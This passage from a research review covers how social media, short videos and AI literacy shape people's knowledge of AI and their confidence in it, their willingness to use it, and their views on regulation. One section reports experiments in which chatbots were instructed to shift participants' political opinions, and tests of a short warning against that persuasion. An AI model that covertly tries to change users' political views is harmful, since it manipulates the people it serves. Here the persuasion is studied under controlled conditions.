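*Connecting Social Media Use With Education- and Race-Based Gaps* (Yang, Brossard and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, also covers gene editing and COVID-19. It concludes that with more social media use, less-educated Americans are less likely than others to gain factual knowledge but more likely to gain the feeling of knowing. If that is right, the people who know least to start with are the most exposed to false confidence. But the study compared different people at a single moment, which is weak evidence that anyone gained either. The associations for AI in the dissertation are also small. On Facebook, for instance, heavier use went with only slightly lower AI scores among the less educated.

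*Artificial intelligence in veterinary education* found an even weaker result. Among 336 veterinary students in Spain and Portugal, those who used social media more each day reported slightly more knowledge and use of AI, with a correlation of only 0.115.

### What feeling informed does in Hong Kong

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Indirect Media Effects on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, also measured actual and perceived knowledge separately, in a May 2023 survey of 1,360 adults in Hong Kong. Participants judged whether ten statements were true or false, such as one saying that AI's key technology is based on machine learning, and scored an average of 5.72 out of 10. They rated their own understanding of AI at an average of 58.78 on a scale from 0 to 100.

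The two averages can't be compared directly, even though they are close, because a self-rating of 59 is not a prediction of getting 59% of the answers right. A harder set of statements would have lowered the score without changing the self-rating.

The researchers were mainly interested in how news about AI leads people to use it. They proposed that people who pay attention to AI in the media assume that others do too, conclude that using AI is normal and approved of, and become more willing to use it themselves.

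The data fitted this chain. The link between people's own attention and the attention they assumed in others was stronger among those who felt they understood AI well (0.33) than among those who didn't (0.18). (As in Yang's table, these figures are in standard deviations.) When the researchers divided people by test score instead, they found no significant differences in any part of the chain.

So how people read the signals around them may depend more on how informed they feel than on what they know. False confidence would then matter even without a particular false belief. But participants answered all the questions at the same time, so those who already planned to use AI might have paid more attention to it and assumed that everyone else was doing the same. Two-thirds of participants also knew at least some basic programming, which is unusual for a general population.

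Kirkpatrick, Boyd and Hmielowski (2025), in *Who shares about AI?*, surveyed 567 Americans in November 2020 and found that seeing more about AI in the media was indirectly linked to sharing more information about it online. People with more exposure tended to feel that AI's effects were close to their own lives and to expect it to perform well, and people with those views shared more. The survey didn't measure whether the information they shared was true.

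### Easy articles and quick headlines

Experiments on other topics offer better evidence about cause. The most relevant is *When science becomes too easy*, a 2017 study by the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and three colleagues at the University of Münster. According to Fradera's summary for the British Psychological Society, the study recruited 73 Germans with an average age of 34 and varied educational backgrounds. They read science articles, some written for the general public and others for experts.

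Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reports that after reading easy articles, people trusted their own judgement of the scientific claims more and felt less need to consult somebody more knowledgeable. The researchers suggest that a simplified account can make readers think they have a fairly complete picture, and call this the easiness effect. Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) had investigated the same tendency five years earlier in *The seduction of easiness*.

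Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* objects that 73 people is a small sample. People's lower confidence after reading the hard articles may also have been accurate, since someone who has struggled through a technical article has good reason to want an expert's help. To show that the easy articles made people *too* confident, the researchers would need to compare confidence with the number of claims people judged correctly.

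The effect could well carry over to short videos about AI, which simplify more than most articles and rarely mention what they have left out. But these experiments mostly used topics people had no prior opinion on. Many viewers already have ideas about chatbots, and a video that contradicts those ideas might make them less confident instead of more.

Watching can also create false confidence in a skill. In 2018 the psychologists Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien reported that people who repeatedly watched someone perform a skill, such as throwing darts or moonwalking, came to believe they could do it better than before, although they had not improved. This seems most relevant to paid demonstrations in which a creator easily completes a task with an AI tool, because a viewer might expect the same result on the first attempt. But using a chatbot takes much less physical practice than moonwalking,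 so watching may teach more. The experiments also provide little evidence about factual beliefs, such as whether a chatbot looks up its answers.

Many people only scroll past a video's title, as most of those who saw "murder" in the title of the AI Species video must have done. *Scrolling to wisdom* (Ruzzante, Cevolani and Panizza, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment on the effect of scrolling by the communication researcher Svenja Schäfer and a similar study by Anspach and colleagues. One was about artificial sweeteners and the other about genetically modified food. In both, participants who scrolled through a feed with many article previews felt they knew more about the subject than people who had seen few or none, but their scores on factual questions didn't match that feeling.

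Neither study had asked people, before they saw the feed, how much they thought they knew. Ruzzante and colleagues did in a larger experiment, and had outside researchers review their plan before collecting any data. They asked 828 Italians to rate their knowledge of six topics, from climate change to a virus that affects cats. Two weeks later, each person scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed with posts about two of the topics, then rated all six again and answered ten factual questions on each.

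Self-rated knowledge of the topics in the feed rose, but so did self-rated knowledge of most of the topics people had not seen. The difference between the two increases was only 0.73 points on a 100-point scale, and the margin of error makes a true difference of more than about 2 points unlikely. The first set of questions may have contributed to both increases by making people think about the topics or look them up.

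If the researchers had looked only at the topics in the feed, they would have reported a significant increase and probably attributed it to the feed. The Harvard survey has this weakness, though its two sets of answers were about an hour apart, compared with two weeks in the feed study.

Ruzzante and colleagues note that many participants failed attention checks, which could have hidden an effect. Reading eight posts in one sitting is also very different from years of scrolling. Even so, their result makes it doubtful that a few headlines about AI would make people feel much better informed. It doesn't rule out false confidence in general, because participants on average overestimated their knowledge, whichever topics they had seen. They were more modest about the cat virus and anti-anxiety drugs, possibly because they saw these as topics for specialists.

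Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, studied physics videos and the illusion of understanding, in which learners wrongly believe that they have had a good, correct explanation, have understood it and need no more teaching. In the first of two experiments, with 244 physics students, some only watched a video, while others also applied its content to a new problem. Those who did the extra task had a much weaker illusion immediately afterwards, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Students who knew less physics beforehand were more prone to the illusion.

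Everyone in that experiment watched the video, so the result can't show how much of the illusion came from watching it. In an earlier study by Kulgemeyer and colleagues, people who read the same kind of explanation as text learned as much and felt they had understood as much, which gives some reason not to blame video in particular. Other work by Kulgemeyer found that people can watch a video that presents a common misconception as fact and feel they have understood the subject well. In a way they have, since they understood what the video said. A clear, friendly video that wrongly says ChatGPT searches a giant database could have the same effect.

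### A trial of short AI videos

None of this research tests whether the style of an AI video makes viewers overconfident. A trial could do so with two videos that use the same 90-second script, checked by specialists, about how a chatbot answers a question. One would have quick cuts, music and a presenter who makes it all sound simple. The other would have a plain voice reading the script over a still diagram. A control group would watch a video of the same length about volcanoes.

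The researchers would randomly assign people to the groups, then ask them about ten statements and have them rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Some statements should cover things the video explained, such as whether a chatbot without web search looks up its answers. Others should cover AI topics that weren't in the video, such as how a program generates pictures. If viewers become more confident about those too, the video has given them a general feeling of expertise. To test structural understanding, the researchers could also ask people to predict which of several questions a chatbot would get wrong.

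Comparing the two versions with each other, and with the volcano video, would separate several outcomes that are easy to confuse:

| Compared with the volcano group | What the video did |
|---|---|
| More right answers, and confidence rises to match | It informed people |
| No more right answers, but higher confidence | It made people overconfident |
| More wrong answers given with near certainty | It made people confidently misinformed |
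| More right answers, but confidence rises further | It informed people and made them overconfident |

If the lively version produced a worse pattern than the plain one, style would be the cause, because the words were identical.

The researchers should repeat all the questions about four weeks later to see whether any gain in knowledge lasts. Viewers may forget the facts but remember that they once understood them, so a video that seemed harmless on the day could leave them overconfident a month later. Asking for self-ratings before the video would also be useful, but Ruzzante and colleagues' experience suggests asking only a random half of the participants, in case the early questions change later answers.

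Such a trial would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,200 for three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. Some would drop out before the second round. *How cognitive elaboration fosters knowledge acquisition on social media*, a field experiment that compared felt with tested knowledge, went from 902 people in the first wave to 663 in the second. To allow for similar losses, the trial should start with about 1,600 people.

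A study with an accurate script could show that a lively style makes people too sure of themselves, but the script would probably not produce many false beliefs. To study false beliefs, researchers would have to use popular TikTok or YouTube videos with their mistakes left in, and tell participants the correct facts at the end of the follow-up. Showing one video a day for two weeks would be closer to how people normally come across AI content, but more participants would drop out before the final questions.

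## Do mistaken beliefs about AI affect choices, and can they be corrected?

A false belief about AI does little harm unless someone acts on it. A person who is certain that a chatbot looks up its answers risks little by using it only to write birthday poems. The belief becomes dangerous when they ask about a drug dose and don't check the reply. So it matters whether people who know less about AI also use it differently.

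### People who know less are keener

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. In four small polls, 64% to 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, as did all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company.

In six of the seven studies, participants took a multiple-choice test. One version had 25 questions on topics such as training data, deepfakes and online privacy. The other had 17, which the researchers had chatbots write to cover a published list of AI skills. In five of these studies the researchers looked for one overall link between test scores and willingness to use AI. The last column of this table, calculated from their published statistics, shows how strong it was:

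| Participants | What counted as being receptive to AI | Variation that test scores accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to have a chatbot help with written assignments | 5% |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | 8% |
| 1,006 adults matched to the US population | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks | 10% |
| 1,000 online participants | Agreeing with statements such as that AI makes life easier | 0.5% |
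| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks | 4% |

In the US sample, people who got ten more questions right scored about one point lower on a seven-point scale of preference for AI. That is a noticeable difference, but most of the variation in preference was unrelated to test scores.

Another study compared 27 countries and found that those with more AI talent were less receptive to AI. It measured talent by job titles, courses and programming activity, which reflect a country's specialists more than its public.

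The tests are also an imperfect measure of whether people understand chatbots. None of the questions cover how a chatbot produces an answer, while one is about American health privacy law. In the 17-question version, "by computer code" counts as a correct answer to how AI systems are programmed, but "using data" does not. Someone who knows that developers train a language model on text instead of writing its rules could easily lose a mark on that question.

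### Does AI seem magical?

Tully and colleagues propose that people who know little about AI find it magical. A person who doesn't know how a program could write a funny story may feel awe when it does, and want to use it. Someone who knows the program works by matching patterns is less impressed. People who scored low on knowledge of AI did agree more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry".

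In the study that asked about both capability and safety, low scorers rated AI as less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. So a belief that AI was better or safer doesn't explain why they were keener on it.

The final study tested the explanation by changing the task. About half of its 1,006 participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. The others considered related tasks that don't, such as checking the outlet's facts. Low scorers were keener than high scorers on using AI for the first kind of task, but less keen on using it for the second. That fits the theory, because fact-checking by computer shouldn't seem magical to either group.

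The evidence that seeing AI as magical makes people want to use it is weaker. Participants rated how magical AI seemed and said whether they would use it in the same sitting, so general enthusiasm could have influenced both answers. In the US sample, the magic ratings accounted for at most about a third of the link between test scores and preferences. The researchers also measured what people knew without trying to change it, so the studies can't show that learning about AI would make anyone less willing to use it.

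Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the study of past use and found that the result depends on the tool. The link between higher test scores and never having used a tool was strong for image generators, health apps and other tools that most participants had never tried. For these tools, the estimated chance that someone had never used one rose from 50% at very low test scores to 82% at very high scores. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. The link for writing assistants became clearer with the original study's statistical controls, so it may be weak rather than absent.

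Careless answers could produce the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random does badly on the test and also appears to have used tools that hardly anyone uses. Tully and colleagues screened participants with attention checks, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Even if people who know less about AI really are keener on it, being keen is not a mistake. A student who knows nothing about language models may get good help from one, while an expert may avoid them out of distaste. To show that ignorance leads to bad choices, researchers would have to record whether people used AI for tasks it does badly.

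Tully and colleagues suggest that companies selling to people with low AI literacy should promote "an aura of magic" by stressing how the product emulates human traits. They add that this is not a call to exploit anyone. The experiments by Hou, Inie and their colleagues give some reason to doubt that human-like wording alone would have much effect.

### Who wants AI regulated?

Mistaken beliefs about AI could also lead to worse political choices. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed about 1,300 American adults in early 2026 and again that summer. Its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) found that 65% in the first survey and 68% in the second said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

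Heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, answered much like people who hadn't used it at all. Party made more difference, and expectations about AI's effect on the country made the most. The last of these figures comes from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*:

| Groups compared | "Too little" regulation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
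| Non-users and heavy users of AI (summer) | 71% and 63% | 8 points |
| Democrats and Republicans (summer) | 80% and 58% | 22 points |
| People expecting a very negative and a very positive effect (early 2026) | 83% and 43% | 40 points |

The gap between users and non-users is small enough to be due to chance, although it was about the same size in both surveys.

Frequent use of AI is a poor indicator of knowledge about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey in which 5,154 American adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right on average, compared with 48% for all adults. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Someone guessing between "accurate" and "inaccurate" would get about half right, so these scores are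 very low unless people could also answer "not sure".

Annenberg's comparison therefore can't show whether better-informed people want more regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) come closer in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which reports a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Those classed as more knowledgeable about AI supported regulating it more, as did those who thought it risky. Support was high in every country. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) concludes from earlier research that support also depends on which risks people have heard about and how the rules are presented to them.

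Frequent users differ from the wider public on whose judgement they trust about regulation. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), daily users preferred an AI company's chief executive to their member of Congress, by 44% to 34%. The public as a whole preferred the member of Congress, by 34% to 26%, and the rest weren't sure. Daily use may lead people to trust a product's maker, or people who already trust technology companies may use their products more.

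### When a policy view needs technical knowledge

Someone who believes that chatbots look up their answers in a database can still have good reasons to support safety tests for AI. Few people who want drug companies to test new medicines could explain how a medicine works. They only need to know that a bad one can hurt people, that patients can't easily judge it for themselves and that the company profits from selling it. The same reasons apply to AI. How much risk to accept, and who should bear it, are partly questions of values. People can also rely on experts they have good reason to trust.

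Technical knowledge matters more when a proposal will succeed only if AI works in a particular way. Suppose a law required companies to delete false statements about people from their chatbots within a day. A model's answers all depend on one very large set of numbers, with no separate entry for each person. A company might block some answers with a filter, but it couldn't simply find the false sentence and delete it. A voter who supports the law because they imagine a database, where deleting a statement is as easy as correcting an address, is relying on a false belief.

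Mistaken beliefs about figures can matter as much as mistaken beliefs about how AI works. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. Many of these people may object to noise or higher electricity bills. But Hao also wrote in *Empire of AI* that one data centre could use a thousand times as much water as the whole district around it, a figure she later corrected. Anyone who objected because of that claim should have reconsidered after the correction.

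One way to tell whether people's support for a law depends on a mistake is to correct the mistake and ask them again. If they still want the law, they have other reasons for it, or they may be reluctant to change their minds. In the welfare survey by Kuklinski and colleagues, hearing the correct facts did not change people's views, but the survey could not show which explanation was right.

### Distrust is not the same as good judgement

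A warning about AI can make people doubt everything a chatbot tells them, or it can help them doubt the right things. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot 100 questions and it gets 80 right:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 |
| After, if the person is only more distrustful | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| After, if the person has better judgement | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 |

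The distrustful person avoids 5 wrong answers but also rejects 20 right ones, while the person with better judgement avoids 11 wrong answers and rejects no right ones. Both might report less trust if asked, so researchers can tell them apart only by recording which answers people accept.

### A warning before a political conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants gave their opinion on a political issue before and after talking to a chatbot for at least three exchanges. The researchers had told the chatbot to change the person's mind. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with an OpenAI model. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

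Some randomly chosen participants first read a four-sentence warning that a language model can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can instruct it to persuade or manipulate.

People who read the warning moved 48% less towards the chatbot's side than people who didn't, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. This was a small difference in absolute terms, about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Their trust in AI in general fell by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

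In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This made no clear difference. They would probably have worked it out from the chatbot's first message anyway.

The researchers measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the protection lasts a week. Every chatbot was trying to persuade, and the experiments did not compare sound arguments with misleading ones, so they cannot show whether the warning helped people tell the two apart. The same warning might make people resist a chatbot that is correcting a conspiracy theory. People's trust in AI held steady, which suggests that they did not simply become hostile to it, but Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that making people more discerning is a separate goal.

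The warning is described as an AI literacy intervention, but it tells people about a possible motive rather than how a language model works. The focus on motive may explain why such a short text had an effect, since most people already know how to be wary of a salesman.

### Does explaining the mechanism help?

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested longer notices about using chatbots for health information. They randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other four read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. Two of these groups read about general risks and two about risks specific to health. Within each pair, one group also read cards on why the risks arise, for example because a model generates text from probabilities and can't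 reliably trace its sources.

Everyone then read the same five conversations between a person and a chatbot, on topics such as diabetes and loneliness, and rated their trust in chatbots for health information from 1 to 5. They also rated how confident they were about deciding when to use one:

| | Effect on trust | Effect on confidence about when to use a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Any risk cards, compared with the disclaimer | −0.45 | −0.14* |
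| Health risks, compared with general risks | −0.26 | +0.06* |
| Explaining the mechanism, compared with not explaining it | −0.21* | −0.06* |

(Effects are in standard deviations. * Not statistically significant.)

The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73. Explaining the mechanism may have lowered trust slightly further, but the study was too small to be sure. The explanation had no noticeable effect on confidence. The study measured trust and confidence immediately after a single reading.

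As with the political warning, nobody tested whether participants became better at spotting wrong answers. Compared with people who saw only the disclaimer, participants leaned less towards chatbots and more towards ordinary web search for medical questions and help with disabilities, but their preference for chatbots as emotional companions didn't change. Whether this selectivity shows good judgement is debatable, since using chatbots for companionship also carries risks.

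Some participants drew false conclusions. One read an example about privacy and concluded that an AI system could retrieve a real person's medical records. A notice meant to correct people's ideas about AI can therefore give them new false ones. Many others wrote that they would verify important information, but few said what or how.

In the group that saw only the disclaimer, the people who knew least about AI trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to rely on one, which offers some support for Tully and colleagues. The cards reduced trust more among people who knew less about AI, and only those who knew more became more confident after reading them. But Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with just two questions and explored these differences after testing their main predictions.

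### Teaching how it works or when to check

The best argument for teaching people how chatbots work is that a chatbot's mistakes look just like its correct answers. An invented reference, for example, is as neat as a real one. People can't learn from mistakes they never notice, so they need some other way to tell where mistakes are likely. Someone who understands that models learn rare facts badly can work out that a chatbot may be wrong about a village museum's opening hours, even if no teacher mentioned that case.

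Limited experimental evidence suggests that teaching people about AI can reduce over-reliance on it. In a study by Chen and colleagues, people who watched a video presenting chatbots as machines were better at rejecting answers that contradicted themselves, but not at rejecting false answers that were consistent. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which short tutorials on machine learning reduced over-reliance on AI, but not for every task or every kind of user.

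A few cards about probability did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot, and a proper course takes far longer than most adults will give it. Tully and colleagues chose not to try to raise people's AI literacy, partly because that is difficult to do in a short time. Advice on when to check is quicker to teach, and people can follow it without knowing what a token is. A lesson could tell them, for example, to open every reference before using it and to confirm any drug dose with a pharmacist.

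Rules like these don't cover every situation, though, and they go out of date as chatbots improve. Someone who learned in 2023 to check all of a chatbot's arithmetic may now waste time on sums that it nearly always gets right. Checking everything is safer but removes much of the reason for using a chatbot.

The two approaches overlap, so a short lesson could teach only the parts of the mechanism that tell people what to check. For example, learning that a chatbot is more likely to be wrong about facts that few people have written about is more useful for this than learning that it predicts the next word. Researchers could compare this lesson with a list of rules and with a general warning by having people decide which of a chatbot's answers to accept when half of them are wrong. A second test a few months later, on a newer chatbot, would show whether people who understood the reason for a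 rule adapted better than people who had only memorised it.

### Do labels on paid content work?

A label saying that someone paid for a post is also a kind of warning. It can help only if people see it, and earlier audits found that creators often leave it out.

A label should work much like the warning before the political conversation. Orchinik and Rand based that warning on the theory that people resist persuasion more once they recognise an attempt to persuade them. Their results are therefore indirect evidence that a label could make viewers discount a paid message. But their warning was four full sentences, shown before the conversation began. A viewer can easily miss the word "ad" in a caption, and the word doesn't explain that the message may be one-sided.

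Viewers who discount a sponsored message don't necessarily judge its accuracy well. A sponsorship label on Hank Green's episode about AI risk gives viewers a reason to be careful, but ControlAI's payment doesn't make any statement in the episode false.

How far viewers should discount a message depends on who paid for it and what they want. If the label is just "ad," viewers have to guess both, which is much harder for a political message than for an ad for a household product.

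The chatbot experiments don't show whether telling viewers who paid for a video would help. Telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference, but they could see that from the conversation. Viewers of a family video that mentions China can't see who paid for it, so the payer's name would give them new information if they recognised it.

Researchers could test the effect of labels by showing people the same Build American AI video with no label, the label "ad", the group's name, or the group's name and a line about the AI investors and executives behind its allied super PAC. If the video contained both true and false claims, the test would also show whether a label helped viewers tell the two apart or only made viewers more distrustful.
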